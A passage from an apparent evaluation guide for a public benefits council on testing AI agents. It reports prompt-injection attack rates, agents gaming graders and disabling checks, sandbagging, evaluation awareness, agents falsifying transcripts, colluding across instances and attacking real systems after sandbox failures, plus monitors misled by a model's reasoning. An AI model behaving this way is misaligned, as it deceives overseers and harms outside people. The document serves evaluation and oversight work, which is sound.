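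After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks transferred well from robust models to weaker ones but hardly at all in the other direction. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, succeeded between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on every other model. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Claude Opus 4.5. Someone who finds an attack on a robust model can therefore probably use it against many others. Attacks collected from a robust model also make a much harder test than attacks collected from a weak one.

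### How to read an attack success rate

A low rate per attempt can still mean a high chance that someone eventually succeeds. As with pass@k, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts, each with probability p, is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a rate of 1 per cent, 100 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Independence is doubtful, however. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates for strong attacks from another Gray Swan test, which can be compared with what the formula predicts:

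| Attempts | Measured success rate | Predicted if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula overestimates the risk because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. When Gray Swan used an earlier version of its automated attacker on Claude Fable 5.1, 9.26 per cent of all attempts succeeded, but nine of the 40 scenarios withstood 200 attempts each. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, a given scenario would have had less than a one in 200 million chance of withstanding 200 attempts.

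Attackers can also learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed. In the 2026 competition, successes against several models rose faster after thousands of attempts, possibly because participants had found an approach that worked and reused it. The council should therefore ask not only what share of attempts succeeded, but also how many scenarios the testers broke and how many attempts that took.

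An agency also has to check what a published success rate counts. In 2025, Zou and colleagues reported 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, which is 3.4 per cent, but they gave an overall rate of 12.7 per cent, apparently because they divided by user sessions. In a 2026 test, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts. The published rate was 8.5 per cent because an attack counted as a success only if the agent's reply also met certain conditions, such as hiding the attack, and only about half of the harmful attempts did. The 16 per cent is the relevant figure for a household whose rent goes to a stranger's account, since the payment is misdirected whether or not the reply meets those conditions.

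These rates are not forecasts for any particular agency. Participants in 2026 could read the conversation up to the point of attack and knew which action they had to trigger. The organisers asked providers to switch off their additional security filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Dziemian and colleagues consider their rates an upper limit for single-turn attacks. They did not study attacks spread over several exchanges, which an applicant could attempt while corresponding with the council for weeks.

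A forecast would also require the number of attacks, which a competition cannot provide. If 20 of the council's 20,000 applicants each try once a year and 1 per cent of attempts succeed, the council should expect 0.2 successes a year, or one every five years. If a fraud ring files 1,000 applications under false names, each containing an attack, the council should expect ten successes from that ring at the same success rate.

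### Testing the whole system

Competitions mostly measure the model, so testers also need to attack a copy of the council's complete casework system. A NIST request for information in the Federal Register (2026) mentions two established principles that organisations now apply to agents. Under least privilege, each part of a system gets only the access it needs. Under zero trust, the system checks every request, even one that comes from inside. A test can show whether the council has put these principles into practice:

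| Part of the system | What the testers do | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Try to make the agent change a bank account with any of its tools | Whether the change is possible at all |
| Data access | Try to make it open another household's file | How many households one attack could expose |
| Approval | Mix manipulated drafts with ordinary ones | What share officers catch |
| Logs | Ask a colleague to reconstruct the attack afterwards | How long it takes, and whether the colleague finds every affected case |

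Limits on permissions and data access matter most because they work even when an attack has fooled the model. But they don't prevent harm the agent can do through its normal duties. The council can't take away the agent's ability to draft an approval, because drafting is its job. Dziemian and colleagues chose harmful actions close to the agent's task, such as marking an email about an urgent deadline as read while sorting the inbox.

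Approval is meant to catch such cases. If 5 per cent of attacks produce a manipulated draft and officers catch 80 per cent of those drafts, 1 per cent of attacks get through. That estimate is too low if the 80 per cent was measured on clumsy attacks, because the attacks that fool the agent may also produce the most convincing drafts. An officer who reads only the agent's summary may see nothing wrong. The test should therefore use drafts from attacks designed to stay hidden. The council could also compare officers who see only the summary with officers who also see the source documents and the agent's actions.

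Testing a whole system can reveal weak points that testing the model alone would miss. Anthropic's filters route some requests from Claude Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the strongest automated attacker, all the successful attacks were on requests that Opus 4.8 handled. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An agency that tested only Fable 5.1 would not have tested the model that did much of the work.

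An agent's vulnerability also depends on how it uses software. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts to redirect it in a restricted programming environment. When it used a graphical interface, attackers had a 78.6 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 200 attempts, or 57.1 per cent with added safeguards. The result from the programming environment is therefore of little use if the council's agent has to click through an old case system.

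The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) describes agents as able to automate repetitive, well-defined and low-risk tasks. Checking an application for missing attachments fits this description, but changing the account that receives a household's rent is not low-risk, even if it takes only one click.

### Comparing models when none is immune

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that comparing models can still inform users about their risks. In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against Gemini 2.5 Pro as against Claude Opus 4.5, a difference that capability scores would not have revealed. The council can use such comparisons to rule out models that are easy to hijack.

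Smaller differences may depend on the test. In Anthropic's results for the strongest automated attacker, the order of its models changed when it switched on a safeguard that inspects incoming material for planted instructions:

| Model, with extended reasoning | Successful attempts without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 13% |
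| Claude Opus 5 | 91% | 18% |

Sonnet 5 looks much safer than the others without the safeguard, but with it all three are fairly close and Fable 5.1 does best. The council should compare models with the safeguards it will have, and ask whether the product it is buying includes them.

Fixed benchmarks built from competitions are also biased against the models that participants attacked. Anthropic points out that these models usually do worse because many of the attacks were tailored to them, so it reports results only for models that were not targets. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1, 9.2 per cent against the most robust model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 per cent against most of the others. If a buyer compared a targeted model's score with an untargeted one's, the difference would reflect how much attention attackers had given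 each model as well as how secure it is.

An agent that resists every attack in a test may still be vulnerable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software. By the rule of three, the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 2.3 per cent, and the rule does not cover new kinds of attack. In a later Anthropic test with 110 browser environments, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 in seven with the safeguards off and in none with them on. OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

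## Why a test score can mislead, and how evaluators check

Suppose the council's agent scores 90 per cent on the closed cases. The confidence interval around that figure allows for chance, but not for a cause that pushes every run in the same direction. Four such causes are common:

| Cause | Example at the council | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Test items in the training data | The model has read a published appeal decision about one of the test households | Score too high |
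| Shortcuts | The agent copies last year's award instead of calculating a new one | Score too high |
| Evaluation awareness | The agent takes extra care with an applicant called "Test Person 12" | Agent looks too safe, but the effect can go either way |
| Faults in the test environment or the model service | The copied income register rejects valid queries | Score too low |

### Test items in the training data

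Contamination lets a model repeat answers it remembers from its training data. If a model has memorised 20 per cent of the items and can solve 70 per cent of the rest, it scores 76 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7). Contamination also makes comparisons between models less reliable, because two models may have memorised different amounts.

A benchmark that is newer than the model rules out memorisation, but the agent may still find the answers during the test. CAISI calls this solution contamination and treats it as a separate problem.

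Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so they look for indirect signs of memorisation. One is a correct answer that appears after almost no work. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (October 2025) looked for such runs in a review of hacking tests and found none. The council could also change the facts of a case, for example by raising the rent from 700 to 740 euros, and recalculate the award. A model that remembers the old award will get the new one wrong. A clear drop in accuracy on altered cases of equal difficulty would suggest memorisation.

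Each test run sends the private test cases to the company that hosts the model, so the council's contract should forbid the company from training on them.

### Shortcuts that earn the score

According to NIST, CAISI considers a model to be cheating when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluator built it. Besides solution contamination, this includes grader gaming, where the agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. Suppose the program counted a file as complete when its list of missing documents was empty. The council's agent would be gaming the grader if it deleted the list.

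CAISI searched its old transcripts for both kinds of cheating. On a benchmark of hacking puzzles, some agents had looked up published solutions. On a programming benchmark, some had read a later version of the software that already contained the fix, and others had disabled the failing check. On a third benchmark, agents had to exploit a particular weakness in a server, but some instead overloaded the server until it crashed.

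On the first two benchmarks, each kind of cheating produced a successful result in 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of runs. On the third, cheating did so in 4.8 per cent. CAISI describes these rates as lower bounds. Even a low rate can inflate a score considerably when few runs succeed. If an agent passes 20 per cent of its runs and 4.8 points of that come from cheating, its score without cheating is 15.2 per cent, so the reported score is almost a third too high.

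Attempts to cheat are much more common than successes. In July 2026, UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reported that every model the institute had examined for cheating on its hacking tests sometimes tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the number of models at five and gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less, and UK AISI takes this as a sign that training methods matter more than ability. The institute reads transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

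Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of this may be misunderstanding, since an agent can't know that a shortcut is forbidden if nobody has told it.

CAISI found this fault in its own instructions, which had not told agents that looking up solutions to the hacking puzzles was against the rules. On another test, its rules were so broad that they forbade research a human expert would normally do. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends stating all the rules the evaluator will enforce, and no others. It also recommends removing leaked answers from the environment, protecting the files used for scoring, and adding checks the agent doesn't know about. The council could tell its agent not to consult earlier awards, then fail any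 run in which it opens one.

### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise that it is being tested, sometimes from clues in the test itself, and behave differently as a result. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) report in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that error messages in AgentHarm, one of the benchmarks behind the joint exercise, showed agents a file path containing the word "benchmark". Researchers noticed this only later.

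An agent that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. An agent can also look more dangerous than it is, if it does things because it believes it is in a simulation that it would not do in real use. One that underperforms on purpose will look less capable than it is. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that doing too well on physics questions would count against it, so it should answer some incorrectly.

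In September 2026, Anthropic published an alignment assessment of incidents in its hacking tests. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly stating that they were simulated. When Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30 per cent figure may not apply to real systems.

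Anthropic also tested whether Mythos 5's stated belief explained its actions. It edited the evidence the model saw at certain points in the original transcript, then reran the model from those points. Stronger signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed its actions. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic initially accepted the model's statements as an explanation for the attack, but now says it should not have made such strong claims based on them.

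A model may be aware that it is being tested even if it doesn't say so. Evaluators look for signs of awareness in the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works, but models don't always write down everything that influences them, and they take some actions without writing any reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 controls how much reasoning it writes, and UK AISI found that it rarely wrote any for the specific actions classed as cheating. The institute also lacked full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

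Suppose an agent recognises the test in half of its runs and mentions this in one-fifth of those. Then 90 per cent of all runs will contain no such mention, but the agent will have recognised the test in 44 per cent of them (0.4 / 0.9).

A more useful check is to compare the agent's behaviour on two versions of each case. The council could run one version with obvious signs of a test, such as round sums and perfect scans, and one that looks like an ordinary file. If the agent opens other households' records less often in the first version, its behaviour depends on those signs. If there is no difference, the signs may not affect the agent, or it may have identified both versions as tests. Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest comparing test behaviour with a baseline from real use.

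### Faults in the environment and the model service

Agents also score lower when their tools don't work or the scoring program rejects correct answers. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from other evaluators. In some tests, tool errors accounted for more than half of the failed tasks. A scoring bug in one set of tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16 per cent. In another set, overly strict limits on acceptable answers understated Claude Opus 4.5's performance by 17 per cent. By contrast, many of the scoring faults that Zhu and colleagues found overstated agents' performance.

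Measures of reliability are especially sensitive to such faults. Kirgis and colleagues examined the transcripts from τ-bench's airline tasks and found that errors and ambiguities had understated leading agents' pass^5 by nearly 50 per cent. Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but the simulated customer gives it false information in 10 per cent of runs. The agent's average score is still 90 per cent, but its pass^5 falls to 59 per cent (0.9⁵).

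The problem can also lie in the model supplied to the evaluator. UK AISI's 2025 review covered 6,390 transcripts from nine unnamed models, each of which had attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times. One model refused the task in at least 30 per cent of its attempts. It usually submitted its refusal as an answer, which the software marked wrong. UK AISI could not say whether the model was able to solve those tasks. Another model had a usage-policy warning in 31 per cent of its transcripts. Two others hardly used their extended reasoning, although the evaluators had set it to "high".

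A pass rate would not reveal any of these problems. The council could catch many of them by recording the model version and the amount of reasoning for every response, and by running the same 20 cases before and after the main test. If the results on those cases change sharply, the host may have changed the model or its settings. Before the test, an officer should complete a few cases using only the agent's tools, to confirm the cases can be solved.

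Not every fault lowers the score. A broken letter tool, for example, would make the agent look safer.

### How evaluators review transcripts

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks can't replace reading transcripts, because designers cannot anticipate every shortcut and because two runs with the same result may differ in how much harm they risked. In a joint paper by UK AISI, CAISI and other evaluators, Dubois and colleagues describe a procedure that starts with a question, which can be broad at first. The council might first ask "Can we trust this score?" and, after reading some transcripts, narrow the question to "How many of the failures were due to faults in the test?" The council should store the scoring program's decision with each transcript.

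**Sampling.** If the council runs 500 cases five times each, it will have 2,500 transcripts, too many to read. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the unusual ones, such as successes that took very few steps, runs that hit a limit, and cases with different results on different attempts. The council could read 40 of these and 40 chosen at random. It should estimate how common a problem is using only the random transcripts, because it picked the others for looking unusual.

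Staff read some transcripts from beginning to end and note anything odd and where it occurred. For longer transcripts, they can start by reading the opening, the end and the steps around an error.

Evaluators then group their notes into categories with written definitions. For refusals, Dubois and colleagues used four: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and persistent refusal. The council might use "misread document", "wrong rule", "tool fault", "gave up" and "other". The "other" category can reveal problems that nobody noticed while reading.

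**Scanning.** A scanner is any automatic method of finding patterns in transcripts. A keyword search can find every "connection timed out", but Dubois and colleagues missed refusals in other wording when they searched for words such as "sorry". A language model can recognise such refusals if its instructions include definitions, examples of what does and doesn't count, and the intended solution. It should also cite the passage supporting its verdict, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which three models review each transcript and rate their confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a detection if the average was at least 5, and people checked every case of successful cheating that it reported.

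**Validating.** People label a set of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's labels, and then compare the two. The set must include transcripts that the scanner did not flag, to show what it misses. In Dubois and colleagues' example, the refusal scanner put 99 per cent of 400 labelled samples in the right one of the four categories. The review also showed that some models gave up by claiming the task was impossible, so the researchers added this to the definition of indirect refusal.

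Refusals are fairly easy to recognise, but other patterns are harder. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for leaked answers, tool failures, tasks that can be guessed, and unclear answer formats. They found verified faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that reading transcripts at random would probably have missed. But the scanners missed some faults, and their accuracy varied greatly between benchmarks, types of fault and models. Human reviewers could also see the scanners' output for the final test set, which may have made them agree with the scanners more often.

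A clean result therefore means little unless the evaluator knows how much the scanner misses. If a problem affects a share r of transcripts and the reviewer detects a share s of those, the rule of three becomes

n ≈ 3 / (r × s)

where n is the number of transcripts the evaluator must check without finding a problem before ruling out a rate of r or higher with 95 per cent confidence. Mohl and colleagues assume that people catch 80 per cent of problems and scanners 50 per cent. To rule out a rate of 5 per cent, people must then read about 75 transcripts, or a scanner must check about 120. For a rate of 1 per cent, the scanner would need about 600.

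When a behaviour is rare, false alarms can outnumber real cases. Suppose 8 of the council's 2,500 transcripts contain a forbidden shortcut, and a scanner catches 7 of them but also flags 2 per cent of the rest. Staff will have only 57 transcripts to read instead of 2,500, but 50 of those will be false alarms. The raw count of flagged transcripts would make the shortcut look seven times as common as it is.

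Very long runs are even harder to review. *Transect* (2026), a tool for reviewing them, combines scanners that extract recorded facts, such as a person's approval of an action, with scanners that use a model's judgement. The council should rely on recorded facts wherever it can, for example by reading the list of files the agent opened instead of asking a model whether the agent respected privacy.

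### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several hacking tests went wrong more seriously when agents acted against real people and organisations. The evaluators had switched off safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Unintended | Unintended | Intended |
| Fault in the test | Some tasks were impossible | The prompts didn't define permitted targets | Some prompts implied that no permitted solution existed |
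| How staff found out | Alert on internal activity, six days after the intrusion ended | Review of old transcripts | Alert on outgoing data, while the test was running |

Between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents exploit weaknesses in software, agents broke into parts of the production systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking for a way to fool the scoring program. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that program worked.

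The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they tried to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. Transcript review depends on an accurate record, so evaluators need logs that the agent can't alter. The council's case system, for example, should keep its own list of the files the agent opens.

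OpenAI had early warnings. In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the test, but they advised that it did not need to stop. After another alert in July, OpenAI took the affected system offline and made some fixes, and testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

OpenAI limited the independent inquiry to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

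Anthropic's four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. In another, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped after identifying its target as real, though it usually continued when Anthropic reran parts of the transcript.

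Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack. But a name that happens to be real could cause trouble in any test. If the council invents an applicant whose home or email address belongs to a real person, a leak from the sandbox would reach a stranger.

The incidents also show that a transcript search can easily miss something. Anthropic's scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of runs with internet access, one of which contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. One type of monitor that Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor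 to treat the systems as simulated. A monitor that judges an agent's actions without reading its explanation should be harder to mislead in this way.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents with open internet access attempted a simulated network attack. In ten of those runs, the agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm. It stopped the tests within about an hour of being alerted.

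Impossible tasks contributed to agents overstepping at both OpenAI and UK AISI, though some of UK AISI's agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Evaluators who include an unsolvable case should therefore give the agent a permitted way to stop. In the council's test, an agent that can't get proof of income should be able to refer the case to an officer and receive full marks for doing so.

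### Realism and containment

A more realistic test tells evaluators more about real use, but it can also do more harm. UK AISI allowed internet access because a human attacker would have it and because agents needed to download tools. The test might have understated what the models could do without internet access, but this access also meant that their mistakes could reach outsiders. Anthropic's later simulation avoided this danger but left the company unsure how the models would act on a real network.

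The evaluators have announced several changes:

- UK AISI will require a justification for internet access, restrict which parts of the network agents can reach, and monitor tests as they run so that it can block actions. It will also check that each task can be solved in the intended way.
- OpenAI plans stronger isolation, regular automated security tests, monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.
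- Anthropic has hardened its test environments and extended its monitoring. Outside partners must meet set requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It has also added tests in which the task has no permitted solution.

CAISI had already changed its practice after finding that some agents looked up answers. Its programming tests now run offline, and its hacking tests let agents only install software and access approved sites. These limits reduce cheating and the risk to outsiders, but CAISI acknowledges that some tasks need full internet access to show what a model can do.

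A benefits test can stay more realistic than a hacking test, because the council can copy most of what the agent needs, including the register and the letter tool. A copied payment system can use account numbers that no bank has issued. The sandbox should contain no passwords that work on live systems. Before the first run, a member of staff should try to send an email and open a live case file from inside the sandbox, because at Anthropic the prompts included a statement that there was no internet access, and nobody had checked it.

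## Pilots, human review and monitoring in real offices

The council's sandbox leaves out officers with forty other files to read and tenants who send the wrong contract twice. More than 40 experts discussed such gaps between testing and real use at the Brookings and Carnegie Mellon workshop in October 2025. In their summary, Tabassi and colleagues say that benchmarks cannot replace assessment in context, partly because an agent's behaviour may shift after release as its users and surroundings change. Field tests can also reveal obstacles in an organisation's procedures. For example, if the council requires two signatures on every refusal, faster drafting may not shorten the wait.

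### Stages between the laboratory and full use

The council can move towards full use in four stages, each of which exposes applicants to more risk than the one before.

| Stage | What the council measures | Comparison | What the stage cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of closed cases | Accuracy, and drafting time if officers take part | Officers who decide the same cases without the agent | How applicants would answer the agent's questions |
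| Running beside staff, without effect | Differences between the agent's drafts and officers' decisions on current cases | Officers' own decisions, with a third officer to settle disagreements | How officers behave when they see a draft |
| Limited live pilot | Errors in final decisions, staff time, waiting times | Applications that go through the usual process, chosen at random | Rare harms and long-term changes in behaviour |
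| Wider release | The same outcomes, by office and group of applicants | Teams that start later, in random order | Effects that appear after every team has started |

A replay can use only what is in the file. If the agent asks about a second job that no officer asked about, nobody knows what the tenant would have said. Running the agent beside staff adds current rents and real blurred photographs, but the agent still sees only the evidence that officers request.

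In a live pilot, assigning cases at random matters because staff might otherwise give the agent the easy ones. Auditors should then recheck decisions from both groups without knowing which group each came from. If officers alone get 5 per cent of awards wrong, auditors must recheck about 1,060 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 8 per cent in the agent's group.

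The British government tested its chatbot in limited pilots. According to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026), 641 people tried it in a test version of the GOV.UK app and asked 2,670 questions in four weeks. For the web pilot, the team ran 99 usability tests with timed tasks, asked 15 people to keep diaries for a week, and scored 419 conversations by hand. Scoring by hand can reveal wrong answers that users did not notice.

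### What government trials have found

The most rigorous published trials tested assistants, which leave more of the work to staff than agents do. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a Colorado trial of a tool that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claimants and their former employers. Eight adjudicators worked through closed claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool, and produced 788 drafts. Six reviewers from the state's labour department compared drafts for the same claim without knowing who or what had written them.

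All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and half believed it saved time. The measured saving was four seconds per draft, which could easily be due to chance. The reviewers had no clear preference for the assisted drafts.

The tool looked much better when compared with the questions the office had originally sent. Reviewers preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54 per cent of 90 comparisons and the original questions in 31 per cent. But they also preferred questions that adjudicators wrote without the tool to the originals, by 56 to 26 per cent. These adjudicators may have been more skilled than average, had more time, or taken more care because they knew they were in a trial. Old files alone are therefore a poor baseline, and the council should also have officers decide the same cases under the same conditions without the agent.

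The trial was small, and managers helped choose the adjudicators. The tool used a small model that could run on the state's own systems, so a stronger model might do better. No claimant answered the new questions, so the trial could not show whether those questions led to better decisions. Reviewers strongly preferred the assisted drafts of two adjudicators who said the tool often suggested new topics. This suggests the tool may reduce differences between staff, but results from two people are weak evidence.

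Caseworkers in a live pilot in Los Angeles County did not use the chatbot they were given much. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* (Chen, Esposito and colleagues) reports on 61 caseworkers at six organisations over 14 weeks, with a non-random comparison group. About 65 per cent of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or roughly one a week, and use declined over time. The results on caseworkers' burden were inconclusive. The chatbot's developer carried out the evaluation with university researchers. The paper also estimates that the chatbot improves accuracy by 40 per cent, but this figure appears to come from a separate experiment with test questions, not from the pilot.

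The British Department for Work and Pensions ran a much larger trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Arzilli, Lynch and Page report an average saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial*. According to Markson's *Copilot trial* (2026), 3,549 staff took part over six months, mostly in central office roles, and 73 per cent reported better work. The quality results are staff's own perceptions. The time savings also appear to be staff estimates, and in Colorado such estimates did not match measured times.

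A pilot in California is closer to the council's plans because its agent fills in benefit applications. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers' service delivery* (2026) reports positive early feedback from social workers. The Colorado adjudicators liked their tool too, so the council should wait for measured results before it relies on this example.

Even a measured time saving can mislead if staff save time by checking less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, recommends measuring the time saved alongside the extra errors in finished work, then calculating a break-even point:

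break-even cost of an error = minutes saved per case / extra errors per case

Suppose officers need 60 minutes per application without the agent and 45 with it, but the share of wrong decisions rises from 5 to 8 per cent. The council loses time overall by using the agent if correcting a wrong decision takes more than 15 / 0.03, or 500, minutes of staff time. This calculation leaves out the harm errors do to households.

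### How to measure what reviewers catch

If an officer approves every draft, the council needs to test the officer and the agent together. The share of final decisions that are wrong is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

where e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the share of wrong drafts that officers correct, and w is the share of correct drafts that they make wrong. If e is 10 per cent, c is 70 per cent and w is 1 per cent, 3.9 per cent of decisions are wrong. A better agent can make this worse. If it gets only 6 per cent of drafts wrong but officers trust it more and correct only 40 per cent of those, 4.5 per cent of decisions are wrong.

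The council can measure c by seeding, which means planting known errors among ordinary drafts:

1. Staff collect drafts that two experienced officers have confirmed as correct.
2. They put one error into each, of a kind the agent really makes, such as using the wrong month's income.
3. They mix these drafts into officers' normal work. Officers know that this happens but not which drafts contain planted errors.
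4. The case system holds back every seeded draft after review, so that no household receives a false decision.
5. Staff count how many errors officers corrected, by type, and how many correct drafts they spoiled.

If officers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 61 to 79 per cent. If they also correct 140 real errors in the same period, there are probably about 200 in total (140 / 0.7), so about 60 reach applicants. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones.

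Agents also differ in how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76 per cent, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's.

### Experiments on over-reliance

Reviewers can miss most errors and still feel confident. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a programming agent. Some of its programs contained a silent defect, which passed the basic checks but broke one of the written requirements. Participants found and fixed 28 of these 71 defects, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes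 on the tasks where they missed it, so a short review may be a better warning sign than low confidence.

Vigilance also seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects right after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. The council's planted errors must therefore be rare. If a third of drafts contain one, officers will stay alert and the test will overstate how many errors they catch on an ordinary day.

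In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) gave 45 difficult questions about food assistance to 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations who help people apply for benefits. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw chatbot suggestions that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. The suggestions raised average accuracy from 49 to 70 per cent. But a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points, and by about two-thirds on easy questions that most of the control group answered correctly. Caseworkers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy (correlation 0.04).

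The caseworkers also ignored some good advice. Even when every suggestion was correct, they got only 65 per cent of the hard questions right. The questions were multiple-choice, and the researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, so an officer with the case file and the rules might do better in both respects.

Whether reviewers correct an AI system's error may also depend on the error's direction. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of schoolwork with a wrong mark of 5 out of 10. Each answer was labelled right or wrong, so the correct mark was easy to work out. When the wrong mark was too low, teachers' own marks were 22 per cent further from the correct one if they were told that the wrong mark came from an AI system instead of a colleague. When it was too high, the stated source made no clear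 difference. If benefits officers behave in the same way, they will let an agent's wrongful refusals stand more often than a colleague's. The council should therefore seed wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals separately.

The design of the review task also affects how many errors people catch. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,784 people checked figures from company reports. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to enter a correction themselves. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. If an officer can approve a draft with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the council is encouraging approval.

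Better displays do not necessarily make human reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people who checked the steps of a computer-using agent. A new interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

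Magesh and colleagues found no sign of over-reliance in Colorado. Adjudicators used the tool's draft unchanged only 22 per cent of the time, and reviewers preferred the edited versions. But people are more likely to make edits when drafting questions than when approving an award. The researchers also did not plant errors, so the trial could not measure how many errors the adjudicators would have caught.

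### Whether agencies can keep a person in the loop

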